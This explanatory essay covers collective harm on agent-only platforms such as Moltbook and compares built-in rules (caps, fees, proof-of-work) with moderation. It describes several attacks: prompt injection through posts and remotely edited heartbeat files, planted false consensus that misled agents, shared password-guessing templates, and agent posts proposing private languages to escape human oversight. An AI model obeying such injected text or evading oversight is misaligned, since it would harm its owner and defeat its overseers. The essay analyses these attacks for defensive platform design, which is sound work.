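# Built-in rules or moderation: preventing collective harm on platforms for AI agents

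## Agent-only platforms and the harms that arise on them

An agent-only platform is an online service that reserves its posting, voting or trading accounts for agents. An agent here is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that takes actions such as posting or paying without a person approving each one. Every agent has an owner, the person or organisation that runs it and could answer for what it does. The platform operator is the company or group that runs the service and sets its rules.

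Agent-only platforms first drew wide public attention in early 2026. They have the same problems as older social networks, such as spam and fraud, but their participants can run around the clock, are easy to copy and may treat a stranger's post as an instruction. An operator can try to prevent harm through the platform's rules, such as by charging for posts or limiting their number, or can remove bad posts and accounts afterwards. Which approach works better depends a good deal on how agents come to a platform and what drives their behavior there.

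### Moltbook

The best-documented case is Moltbook, a discussion forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht set up an agent he named Clawd Clawderberg and described to it a forum like Reddit where only agents could post directly. He has said that the AI wrote all the code. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote them up or down, while people can look on. Votes affect the author's score, called karma, and the ranking of posts, which influences what other agents read.

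Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, where it can open files and use messaging accounts. Owners extend it with "skills", files of written instructions that sometimes come with small programs. Moltbook is installed as a skill. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes the installation process two or three days after launch. The owner sends the agent a link to a file called skill.md on Moltbook's server. The agent reads the file and runs the commands in it, which download further instructions and register an account. The agent then sends a "claim link" to the owner, who posts on X to confirm ownership.

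*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) points out that registration takes a single request to the server with no proof of identity. The human check, by email and a post on X, comes only after that, so an account can exist with nobody vouching for it. In June 2026 the site's own counter showed about 2.9 million registered agents and about 207,000 that a human had verified.

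Agents return to a platform because of the heartbeat, a scheduled check-in at which an agent fetches instructions or content from the platform and acts on them. OpenClaw has a built-in timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a list of recurring tasks. The skill file contains a request to add Moltbook to that list. At each check-in, the agent downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows it line by line, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval in the file was four hours or more when Willison read it on 30 January, but Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data run to 9 March, report 30 minutes.

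Under this arrangement, the operator can edit one file and, within hours, change what many thousands of agents do. Willison immediately noted that anyone who broke into the site could do the same. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that OpenClaw runs the heartbeat in the same session as the owner's conversation with the agent but does not display it by default. Something the agent read on Moltbook overnight can therefore shape its advice to the owner the next day, with no sign of where it came from.

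Moltbook grew very fast and then shrank. Five days after Schlicht began work, the site claimed 1.5 million agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed it from 27 January to 6 October and collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from only 184,909 agents. The number of agents active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold. In early October, agents still wrote roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time.

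Some of this is the work of people. In Moltbook's first week, Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found a flaw that let anyone pose as any agent on the site, and told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Moltbook fixed the flaw and later added a puzzle that a language model solves faster than a person can, but a person can hand the puzzle to a model. De Marzo and colleagues think there are too many posts for people to have typed most of them, which seems right. Still, a count of bad behaviour on Moltbook combines what agents did with what their owners did. The famous posts are the least reliable evidence, because many of those shared on X turned out to be fakes.

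On 10 March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price and hiring Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr. OpenAI had hired Steinberger the month before, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta may have valued Moltbook's accounts more than its conversations. In an internal post that TechRound quotes, Meta executive Vishal Shah called Moltbook "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Digital Today reported that within days of the purchase, new terms of service made users fully responsible for what their agents do. Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership.

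### Marketplaces, registries and payment networks

Agent-only environments include more than forums. By February 2026 one directory listed more than 50 services for agents, and Zhang and colleagues sort a sample of them by their human counterparts: Clawdslist and MoltWork for classified advertisements and freelance jobs, ClawArena for betting on events, and Clawnch for launching crypto tokens. Registries let agents find and identify one another. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, gives each agent a machine-readable "Agent Card" that lists its abilities and how to reach it. Payment networks let agents spend money. 張 (2026), in *AI代理2026社交網絡*, describes a Mastercard scheme that uses a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to record what an owner has authorised an agent to do. A weakness of registries, according to the same article, is that a signed Agent Card proves who issued the agent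 but not on whose behalf it is currently acting.

### Five kinds of collective harm

Collective harm is damage caused by many agents acting together or at once, even if each act looks harmless. Reading posts one at a time is a poor way to find it, because it shows up in quantities, patterns and votes. In *Humans welcome to observe* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label 44,376 posts from Moltbook's first days. It classed 73% as "safe" and 1.4% as "malicious", a category that includes scams and leaks of private data. Those figures make the forum look fairly tame, but they don't measure collective harm.

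Flooding is the simplest case. De Marzo and colleagues found 33,578 posts, 0.8% of the total, buried under repetitive comments from small groups of automated accounts. Those threads held about 10 million comments, around half of all the comments the researchers had stored. No single comment did damage, but together they made the threads unreadable and would have distorted any statistic that included them. Flooding is a borderline case under the definition because it does not need many agents. Jiang and colleagues traced a cluster of 4,535 nearly identical posts to one agent that posted at intervals of under ten seconds.

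A subtler harm is false consensus, where one party makes a claim look widely shared by voicing it through many accounts. Running many accounts while posing as many parties is known as a Sybil attack. To measure what apparent agreement does to an agent, Zhang and colleagues built a closed copy of Moltbook, so that no real agents would come to harm, and planted misinformation where OpenClaw agents would meet it during their heartbeats. They then tested the agents on tasks in software security, finance and academic references. Of the signals that make a claim credible, perceived consensus did the most to mislead, with agents going wrong in up to 61% of cases. Some of the false claims passed into the agents' long-term memory and affected later sessions too. These are the worst rates across the conditions, on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, so they mark what can happen and not what usually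 does. But the planted posts contained no hidden commands at all, and on the real site somebody with a few dozen accounts could produce the same appearance of agreement cheaply. (Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the first 1.5 million accounts.)

Malicious instructions can also spread on these platforms. A language model does not reliably separate text it should consider from text it should obey, and a prompt injection exploits this by hiding commands in ordinary-looking content. OpenClaw agents are badly exposed, according to Platformer, because they have access to private data, read material from strangers and can send messages out. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts that circulated attack methods, including templates for breaking into remote servers by repeatedly guessing passwords, and the posts stayed up. Jiang and colleagues found that posts openly asking for unsafe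 actions drew downvotes fairly consistently. This was weak resistance, since only 1,084 of the site's 6.7 million comments ever received a downvote. De Marzo and colleagues argue from network theory that even a weakly contagious message could persist on Moltbook. In most populations, a contagion dies out unless it spreads easily enough to pass a level called the epidemic threshold, but this threshold vanishes in networks where a few hubs have an enormous number of connections. The researchers infer this from the pattern of activity on Moltbook and did not observe a message spreading that way.

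Collusion means that agents, or their owners, coordinate for their own gain at the expense of others on the platform. On a marketplace, for example, sellers' agents might all keep their prices high. The evidence for collusion on Moltbook is weaker than for the other harms. Riegler and Gautam, as summarised by Zerhoudi and colleagues, identified coordinated networks of bots in a sample of 19,802 posts. More than 500 posts proposed new languages for agents, some to save on text and some to escape human oversight. A private language would help agents collude, but at least some of the posts about talking in private seem to have been advertisements for commercial products. Proposals to collude are also much easier to find than collusion itself, since those who succeed at it have good reason to hide it.

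Manipulation for votes or sales was visible within days. Four of the ten most upvoted posts that Jiang and colleagues collected named a crypto token in their titles. The top post, "A Message from Shellraiser", had 316,857 upvotes, far more than the 184,909 agents that De Marzo and colleagues saw post or comment in eight months. Either accounts that never posted or commented cast a large share of those votes, or some accounts voted more than once. In either case, the count would not reflect what agents thought of the post. Another poster announced in the title that the post was farming karma and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it.

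### Rules that change what pays

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested participants to produce a desired outcome. It reverses the usual approach in game theory, which is to take the rules as given and work out what the participants will do.

Suppose a marketplace ranks sellers by their ratings and lets any account leave one. An owner whose agent sells there can open a hundred accounts and post a hundred perfect ratings for almost no money. If each fake rating brings in 40 cents of extra profit, the owner makes 40 dollars. Now suppose the operator lets only accounts that have bought from a seller rate it, and keeps 1 dollar from every sale. The owner can still buy from their own agent and get back all but that dollar, but each fake rating now loses them 60 cents. An owner who wants to make money will therefore stop, and the operator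 doesn't have to decide which ratings are genuine.

The example also shows the method's limits. If a fake rating were worth 3 dollars in extra profit, fraud would still pay, at 2 dollars apiece. Honest sellers also have to pay the fee. And the calculation holds only if potential fraudsters compare gains with costs.

### Whose incentives a rule acts on

That assumption is roughly safe on a platform for people, but on one for agents it is much less clear who, if anyone, is doing the comparing.

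An agent's owner is the obvious person to influence with incentives. Owners want money, attention, a well-informed assistant or amusement, and they pay the bills and can switch the agent off. Someone promoting a token through a hundred accounts will probably use fewer if each account costs more.

The effect of a posting fee also depends on the goal in the agent's instructions. An agent told to sell as many goods as possible within a 50-dollar budget has a reason to post less if there is a fee, but an agent told to take part in a community has nothing to weigh the fee against. Most of Moltbook's agents are of the second kind. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no reward, token or practical motive for taking part, only a statement in the instruction file that communities need participation, with the advice to "be the friend who shows up". They think the agents take part because language models tend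 to follow the text they are given.

Habits from training also shape agents' behaviour, alongside owners' instructions and rewards. Platformer relays the writer Scott Alexander's observation that Claude, the model behind many Moltbook agents, tends to drift into talk of consciousness when it converses with copies of itself. That would explain why the subject is so common there without owners asking for it or rewards producing it. Training that favours agreeableness may also partly explain why agents rarely downvote, though their instructions surely matter too. Downvotes made up 0.31% of the votes in the main sample that De Marzo and colleagues analysed, compared with the 10 to 20% that Zerhoudi and colleagues give as typical of Reddit. Whatever the cause, agents downvote too rarely for an operator to rely on them to vote down bad posts.

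A price has no direct effect on an agent that does not weigh costs. The agent will keep posting until its money runs out or a rule on the server stops it. The price can still work through the owner, who can rewrite the agent's instructions, set a budget or remove the platform from its heartbeat (its scheduled check-ins), but only after noticing the charge. An agent that posts once at every half-hourly check-in will have posted about 1,440 times before a monthly bill arrives.

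## How a built-in rule differs from moderation

An operator who wants to stop an agent from posting 1,440 times a month could cap each account at ten posts a day, and the server would refuse any further posts, whatever they contained. Alternatively, a reviewer could read some of the posts, decide that they are spam and close the account. The cap is a built-in rule, which makes an act impossible, costly or unrewarding before it happens, without anyone judging the particular case. The reviewer is moderating, which means that a person or program judges particular content or accounts, usually after they appear, and removes, demotes or punishes them.

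A written instruction differs from both a built-in rule and moderation. The platform may, for example, tell agents to post no more than ten times a day, but it leaves it to them to comply. Such instructions are easily mistaken for built-in rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues list a "content filter" of 14 February among Moltbook's hard constraints, but they describe an instruction in the skill file not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community. Written instructions work on some agents some of the time. In the simulated markets in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement.

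### Regimentation and enforcement

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs interact, were working on this distinction long before language models. They call a rule of conduct a norm. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes two ways to put a norm into effect: regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and enforcement, which leaves them possible but detects and responds to them. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a norm that passengers pay before they board a train. A railway could regiment this norm with a ticket barrier that nobody can climb, or enforce it by fining people who board without a ticket and having a guard remove anyone who refuses to pay the fine.

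*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) formalizes the difference by representing a system as a map, with points for the possible situations and paths for the sequences of actions that connect them. Regimentation closes some of the paths, while sanctions leave every path open but make some less attractive. Regimentation therefore takes away some of the agents' autonomy, including the freedom to break a norm for a good reason. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a driver who has to speed in an emergency. It also points out that designers often cannot build the hard constraint in the first place.

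*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum) discusses both built-in rules and moderation for electronic institutions. These are software environments that fix the roles agents can take, the messages they can send and the order in which they can send them, regardless of how the agents work internally. In an auction, for example, the software would accept a bid only from a registered bidder and only while bidding was open, so even a dishonest or badly written agent could not bid late.

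*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) makes the classic argument for settling rules in advance. It imagines a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. One programmer could not plan for all of them, especially as robots came and went. If the robots instead resolved each conflict as it arose, they would have to negotiate at every step, or a central arbiter might be "deluged by pleas". The paper proposes social laws, such as a rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path. If all of them obey, there are no head-on collisions and nobody has to arbitrate.

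They also showed how inefficient a crude law can be. On a square grid of paths, their first traffic law makes every robot follow a single snaking route through all the points. No robots collide and each one eventually reaches its goal, but on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose goal lies one step behind it has to travel 9,999 steps. Their second law requires robots that can detect their immediate neighbours. It sets out one-way lanes with priority rules at the junctions, which let robots take fairly direct routes without colliding. This law was better, but it took more design work and better-equipped robots. Finding a useful law automatically is, in general, NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

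Nothing stops a robot from driving on the left, though, so keeping right is not regimentation. The theory assumes that programmers obey. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that when different people design the agents, it might be irrational for them to follow some of the laws. On a platform open to strangers, a social law is only a written instruction until a server enforces it.

Regimentation is always a built-in rule, but enforcement can be either a built-in rule or moderation. For example, a server might automatically suspend any account that posts a hundred times in an hour. This is enforcement, because the hundredth post still appears. Automatic penalties like this count as built-in rules, because no one has to judge the posts and an owner who knows the rule can work out the penalty in advance. A suspension is moderation if it depends on someone deciding that the posts were abusive.

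### Prices, code and a wider meaning of moderation

The split between regimentation and enforcement leaves out prices. A fee neither makes posting impossible nor punishes anyone for it. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999) includes prices among four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which means the physical world or, online, the code. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, pay for advertisements against it, tax it or limit the nicotine in cigarettes. Law and norms work by threatening punishment afterwards, except where people have absorbed the norms. Prices and architecture, which built-in rules mostly use, constrain people at the moment they act.

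Lessig argued in a later essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, that programmers build values into software whether or not anyone asks them to, and that private interests choose those values where governments stay out. He was therefore not recommending code as a neutral way of keeping order. On an agent-only platform, an operator who sets a posting fee likewise decides who can afford to speak, even if no one rules on any individual post.

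Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, rejects the contrast between built-in rules and moderation. He defines moderation as all the governance mechanisms that structure participation to help people cooperate and to prevent abuse. Its four basic techniques are excluding people, charging them, organising content (which includes deleting it) and setting norms. A moderator can use any of these automatically or by hand, openly or secretly, before or after the act, and in a centralised or decentralised way. By this definition a 5-dollar registration fee is moderation, so it makes no sense to ask whether fees work better than moderation.

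Grimmelmann is right that these tools form one family and that most communities use several at once. But his categories also show the narrower distinction at issue here, between tools that need a judgement on the particular case and tools that don't. The two groups differ in what they cost to run, how fast they act and how they go wrong. Timing distinguishes them less reliably. Grimmelmann classes spam filters as acting after the event, while *Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023) classes automated detection of banned content as prevention beforehand. Both are reasonable, since a filter acts after the author has written something and before most readers see it.

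### Hard cases

A decision usually needs moderation if two honest reviewers with the same facts could disagree about it, as they could about whether a post is a scam. A built-in rule can handle questions that leave no room for such disagreement, such as whether a post is an account's eleventh of the day.

By this test, a filter that blocks scams before publication is still moderation, because it has to assess what a post means and can wrongly block a warning about a scam. A filter that blocks any text in the format of a secret access key is closer to a built-in rule, because it only checks the post for a pattern that the operator fixed in advance. Chiao and Harel note that when users flag posts and the platform quickly takes them down, the removal formally comes after publication but approximates prevention. On Moltbook, removal would have to happen within seconds to have this effect, because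 half of the posts that received any comment got their first within 55 seconds.

A ban on repeat offenders combines a built-in rule with moderation. If an account loses its access after three confirmed scams, the counting is automatic, but somebody has to judge whether each case was a scam. The ban is only as accurate as those judgements, and it also adds a deterrent. Grimmelmann argues that the threat of exclusion only works on users who have enough invested in their identity to mind losing it.

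A bond can also combine the two. Requiring senders to put down money before posting is a built-in rule, but if they lose it only when a reviewer finds the post abusive, the decision to take it is moderation. The arrangement is therefore only partly automatic, and the reviewer's decision is the part most likely to cause disputes.

A waiting period for new accounts is a built-in rule because it applies to everyone and depends only on the date of registration. It still relies on the generalisation that new accounts are more likely to cause trouble. An honest newcomer has to wait as long as a spammer, and nobody checks which is which.

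### The argument for built-in rules and the replies to it

The argument for built-in rules has four premises. Agents act faster than reviewers can respond. Their owners can easily replace any account that a moderator closes. Some of the harm comes from many posts together, not from any one post. A rule can operate without examining content. If all four are true, an operator who waits for harm and then removes it will always act too late. Each premise has some merit, but the counterarguments are stronger than they would have been a few years ago.

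**Speed.** The most active long-running agent that Zerhoudi and colleagues observed on Moltbook made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. No human team can keep up with that. Even in 2015, Grimmelmann estimated that YouTube would need three shifts of 6,000 employees to check every video before it appeared. Late removal is also worse on a platform for agents, because deleting a malicious post doesn't help an agent that has already run the commands in it. Platformer pointed out that Moltbook, unlike any mainstream social network, had opened channels for spreading malware onto its users' devices.

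Reviewers no longer have to be human. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to label 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments. It turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and gave it the label of the closest group of examples from posts that Jiang and colleagues had already labelled. This takes little enough computing to run on every post as it arrives, and a language model could then check the doubtful ones more carefully.

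However, a fast program can still mislabel posts. The program rated 39% of items safe and 7.2% malicious, compared with 73% and 1.4% in the posts it learned from. Some of the difference may be real, because the larger collection includes comments and later weeks. But the program also rated only 0.22% of political items safe, which is hard to believe and suggests that it partly confused a text's subject with its tone. Even a 1% error rate would mean about 25,000 mistakes across the collection. And if the reviewer is a language model, an attacker can hide commands to it in a post. Such commands can't affect a cap on posts, because the cap applies regardless of what a post says.

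**Easily replaced accounts.** If registering takes one request to a server, the owner of a closed account loses very little. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had fallen silent more than two days before the data ended, and they describe agents on Moltbook as disposable. That description may go too far, because the data look the same whether an owner lost interest or moved on to a new account.

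The same study also has the best evidence for bans. Ten accounts, out of 30,528 authors, produced 141,258 of the items that the program labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious, or 20.5% of the total. Closing those ten accounts would have taken little work, and it would have removed a fifth of the problem if the labels are roughly right and the owners had not come back. We don't know whether they would have, because they seem never to have had a reason to leave. A moderator can also target the behaviour. The comments of the most prolific of the ten were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.934 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A new account posting from the same template would be easy to recognise, at least until its owner changed the template.

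Grimmelmann separates abuse, where the content itself is the problem, from two kinds of overuse: congestion, which overloads the equipment, and cacophony, which makes it hard to find anything worth reading. A reviewer who looks at one message at a time can miss overuse or false consensus, because each message may be harmless on its own. A built-in rule that charges for messages or caps their number acts directly on quantity.

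Moderators can judge a thread, an account or a group of accounts that post the same text at the same time, so this objection holds only against reading posts one by one. De Marzo and colleagues found the flooded threads on Moltbook by looking for such patterns, and an operator has better data than outside researchers. Built-in rules can also miss the combined effect of many accounts. A cap of ten posts a day per account lets an owner with a hundred accounts post a thousand times a day, unless something else links the accounts.

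Rules that ignore content take little effort to apply, give the same result every time and work even on private messages that the operator cannot see. Grimmelmann observes that software has high fixed costs but low costs per case, and that it works best with hard facts, such as the number of messages a user has sent. However, harm often doesn't show up in such facts.

Chiao and Harel use a thought experiment to explain this weakness of built-in rules. Suppose you could press a button that made one person lose interest in punching another. Most people would press it. Now suppose the button prevented everything the law defines as assault. Canadian law counts any intentional touching without consent, so the button would also prevent unsolicited hugs and pats on the back. A rule that blocks a whole category of acts works well only if the category closely matches the harm. On a forum for agents,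 a posting cap would silence an agent that was warning others about malware as well as one that was spreading it, whereas a moderator can tell the two apart.

Moderators can also correct their mistakes, at least in principle. They can restore a post they wrongly removed, and its author has a reason to complain. If a fee discourages someone from writing a post, nobody appeals. Moderators can also respond to a new kind of abuse on the day it appears, while a fixed rule stays the same as attackers look for ways around it. Operators can revise rules, and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* sketches a system that monitors agents and changes the norms while it runs. But someone still has to notice that the old rule has failed, which usually means looking at what agents are doing.

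Chiao and Harel conclude that the volume of online speech is a strong reason to favour prevention, but that prevention suits some acts much better than others. It works best where a rule can define the act precisely, the stakes are high and people agree on the norm. Leaking access keys meets all three conditions, whereas manipulative argument meets perhaps one.

### Voting on Moltbook

Moltbook had a form of moderation in the votes it copied from Reddit, which were supposed to push bad material out of sight. They hardly worked. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments, about one in 6,200, received a downvote. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and nearly 3.2 million upvotes. The ten accounts that produced a fifth of the harmful items received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

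Karma was no better as a guide. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.050 between an agent's karma and its number of posts and comments, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had posted four times. The researchers think such accounts got their karma from outside normal participation. Upvotes on a post were also almost unrelated to its length (0.063) or to whether it contained a link (0.018). But length and links are poor measures of quality, so these two figures are weaker evidence than the votes for the ten harmful accounts.

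The most likely reason agents rarely voted is that voting was not a step in the heartbeat checklist they actually carried out, although the skill file recommended upvoting helpful posts. Around 1 March, Moltbook added a step telling agents to upvote whatever they "genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, in the few days of data that followed. The new step did not encourage downvotes.

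A voting system designed for people failed when the agents using it had no reason to vote. That failure is weak evidence of how trained reviewers, or AI reviewers with a clear policy and the power to close accounts, would have done. Zerhoudi and colleagues recommend feeding their classifier's results into a queue for human review, alongside limits on prolific posters, but their study did not test that combination.

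### What a fair comparison would measure

The number of removed posts is a poor measure of harm prevented, because it goes up when a platform gets worse. It would be better to measure how many agents read a harmful post, how many acted on it and what damage followed, including any that moved to another platform. Even a good measure of harm is not enough by itself, because a rule can prevent harm by blocking useful activity too. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of forbidding robots to move, which would prevent collisions but also keep the robots from getting anywhere.

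The second measure is therefore how much good activity is lost. For moderation, this is mainly posts and accounts that reviewers removed by mistake, which an operator can estimate by having someone recheck a sample. For built-in rules, it is mainly posts that were never written and newcomers who gave up. These leave no record, so the operator needs a comparison group to estimate them, which it could create by charging a fee in only some communities.

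A comparison of built-in rules and moderation should count more than the operator's expenses. Grimmelmann includes the work of flagging posts and appealing removals, as well as servers and staff, and he notes that people can agree that a burden is worth bearing and still disagree about who should bear it. Automation can save the operator a lot of money. Yahoo cut its customer support costs by a million dollars a year when it automated much of the moderation on Yahoo Answers. A posting fee may look even cheaper to the operator, but only because the agents' owners pay it.

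Resistance to adaptation takes the longest to measure, because attackers need time to respond. Cryptocurrency posts made up 15.1% of posts in Moltbook's main community in the week before 25 February and 53.1% in the week after. A study that ended on 24 February would have suggested that the written instruction against them was working. The cause of the increase is uncertain, because Moltbook also relaxed its rules on following other agents and introduced its verification puzzle on 25 February.

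Grimmelmann warns that no common scale exists for what he sees as the goals of moderation: a productive community, open access and low cost. Even with all four measurements, an operator will still have to decide how much good activity to give up for a given reduction in harm. The comparison also has to give the rule and the moderation system the same budget and the same attackers, and use a competent version of each. It would be unfair to compare a carefully chosen fee with Moltbook's votes, or an experienced moderation team with a fee picked at random.

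## Charging to post

People have tried for more than thirty years to reduce unwanted email by charging senders, and much of what they learned applies to agents. A posting charge is money, computation or time that a sender must spend on each message. It is a built-in rule because it applies to every message regardless of content, and it works by changing whether a message is worth sending.

Commercial senders send a message if they expect it to earn more than it costs. This happens when p × v > c, where p is the fraction of messages that lead to a sale, v is the profit from each sale, and c is the cost of sending each message. Email makes c tiny, so sending can be profitable even when p is tiny. Laurie and Clayton report in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* that in 2004 spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, and roughly 0.003% of emails led to a sale. An advertiser therefore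 paid about $1.67 for each sale, so spam was worth buying for any product with a higher profit per sale.

The condition leaves out the readers, who spend time deleting the message or money on a filter. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of damage for every dollar of revenue. Because the costs are only American and the revenue is worldwide, the global ratio was probably higher. The figures are old and concern people reading email, but they explain why charging is attractive. Adding a charge f changes the condition to p × v > c + f. If spam earns so little per message, even a very small charge should make most of it unprofitable.

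### Computational postage

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders spend computing time instead of money. Before sending an email, a computer would have to solve a puzzle that was fairly hard to solve but easy to check. Someone who writes twenty emails a day would hardly notice a few seconds of computing for each, but a spammer with a million to send would run out of computer time. A central authority would hold a secret key that made the puzzle easy, so it could let approved bulk mailers send email with less computing.

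Adam Back came up with a similar scheme independently in 1997, called hashcash, which needs no central authority. It uses a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length string of zeros and ones that looks random. The only practical way to find a text with a particular kind of result is to keep trying. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes a process that works like this for email:

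1. The sender's computer writes a short text that contains the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. It runs the text through the hash function and checks whether the result starts with the required number of zeros.
3. If it doesn't, the computer changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Each additional zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million.
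4. Once it finds a number that works, it attaches the text to the email as a token.
5. The recipient's computer runs the hash function once to confirm the zeros. It also checks the address, the time and a list of the tokens it has already accepted.

The token contains the recipient's address, so a spammer can't use one token for many recipients. The list prevents anyone from using a token twice with the same recipient. Tokens expire, so the list doesn't grow forever.

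Back saw that an attacker could spend a year preparing tokens that were all valid on the same day and then send everything at once. He suggested requiring tokens to include something nobody could know in advance, such as that week's winning lottery numbers. The scheme also favours people with fast processors. Laurie and Clayton describe a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a good desktop computer and an hour or more on a handheld organiser. Later researchers designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between machines, and reduced the gap between the slowest and fastest to a factor of four.

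Email has to use tokens that the sender prepares alone, but a platform with its own server can set each puzzle when an agent connects, so the agent can't solve it in advance. The server can also make the puzzles harder when it is busy and drop them when it is not.

### How hard the puzzle has to be

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton worked out how long a puzzle would have to take to stop spam. They first considered a spammer who buys computers. A 500-dollar machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity adds 25 cents and the internet connection at most another 25, for a total of about 100 cents. If the spammer earns 0.005 cents per email, the machine has to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes 4.3 seconds per email limits the machine to about that number.

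But spammers would adapt, and Rao and Reiley warn that anti-spam proposals tend to fail to account for this. If puzzles made spam scarcer, its price would rise, and spammers had charged as much as 0.1 cents per email in the past. At that price, an advertiser would pay $33.33 for each sale, which would still make sense for mortgage leads worth $50 or mobile phone sales worth about $85. To make spam unprofitable at this price, Laurie and Clayton would limit each machine to 2,000 emails a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds. They assume that a machine must earn $2 a day, half for its running costs and half for the spammer's wages. If the spammer were willing to work for nothing, the puzzle would have to take twice as long.

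Many spammers used viruses to take over other people's computers instead of paying for their own. Estimates of the number infected by a single virus, MyDoom, ran from half a million to three million, so Laurie and Clayton also considered a spammer with a million hijacked computers. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To keep spam down to 1% of that number, each hijacked computer could send no more than 250 emails a day, so each email would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes. Hijacking would also be hard to detect, because an infected computer could solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing.

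But these limits are close to what ordinary people send. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times higher, but spammers would buy machines that solve puzzles up to four times faster than other people's, which reduces the margin to a factor of 8. The hijacked computers would be a mixture of fast and slow, so no such adjustment is needed, and their limit of 250 is about 4 times the average. Laurie and Clayton thought a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude.

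They then looked at the records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider on one weekday. Of these, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails, but 1.56% sent more than 4 times that number and 0.62% more than 8 times. The harder puzzle would therefore have stopped nearly 800 customers of this one provider from sending some of their legitimate email. Some of them ran mailing lists and might have received an exemption, but others were probably businesses that wrote to a lot of people.

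The hourly figures were worse. A spammer's computer can solve puzzles all night, but many people switch theirs on shortly before they write. Spread evenly over the day, the limits come to 83 and 11 emails an hour, and between 5% and 13% of legitimate users exceeded them. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle on every email could not work. They calculated this rather than testing it, and some of their inputs were rough guesses, but better guesses would have to change the answer by a factor of a hundred or more for the idea to work.

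### A price that depends on the sender's record

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accept this conclusion for puzzles that are equally hard for everyone, but argue that the difficulty can vary by sender. In their scheme, new senders get hard puzzles until they have sent a certain number of emails without any detected spam. The puzzles then become easy, but a single detected spam makes them hard again for the same number of emails.

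They simulated this with a hard puzzle that took 350 seconds, an easy one that took 10 seconds, and a penalty that lasted 14 emails. They assumed a spam filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. On average, spammers' computers had to work for 349 seconds per email and honest senders' computers for 52 seconds. For someone who sends 60 emails a day, that adds up to 52 minutes of computing, but a home computer can do it in the background.

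The scheme works even with a filter that misses a lot of spam. In a version with puzzles of 370 and 20 seconds and a ten-email penalty, spammers still averaged 348 seconds per email when the filter caught only 60% of their messages, because each catch meant the longer puzzle for their next ten. False alarms matter much more. With puzzles of 350 and 10 seconds and the same penalty, honest senders averaged 41.5 seconds per email if the filter wrongly flagged 1% of their messages, and barely more than 10 seconds if it never did. About three quarters of the 41.5 seconds was therefore due to the filter's mistakes.

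Liu and Camp's scheme therefore depends on moderation to decide which messages are spam. They also point out that similar systems had not reduced spam worldwide, and that their model assumes everyone adopts it at once, which rarely happens. An agent-only platform doesn't have this adoption problem, because the operator can require every account to solve a puzzle from the first day.

### The attention bond

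A puzzle uses up computing time even when the recipient wants the message. With a bond, the sender of a welcome message can get the money back. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond", with the amount set by each recipient. If a recipient asks for 10 cents, a stranger has to put up at least that much or the system discards the message. After reading a message, the recipient decides whether to keep the money or return it. They can also add the sender to a list of people who no longer need to post a bond.

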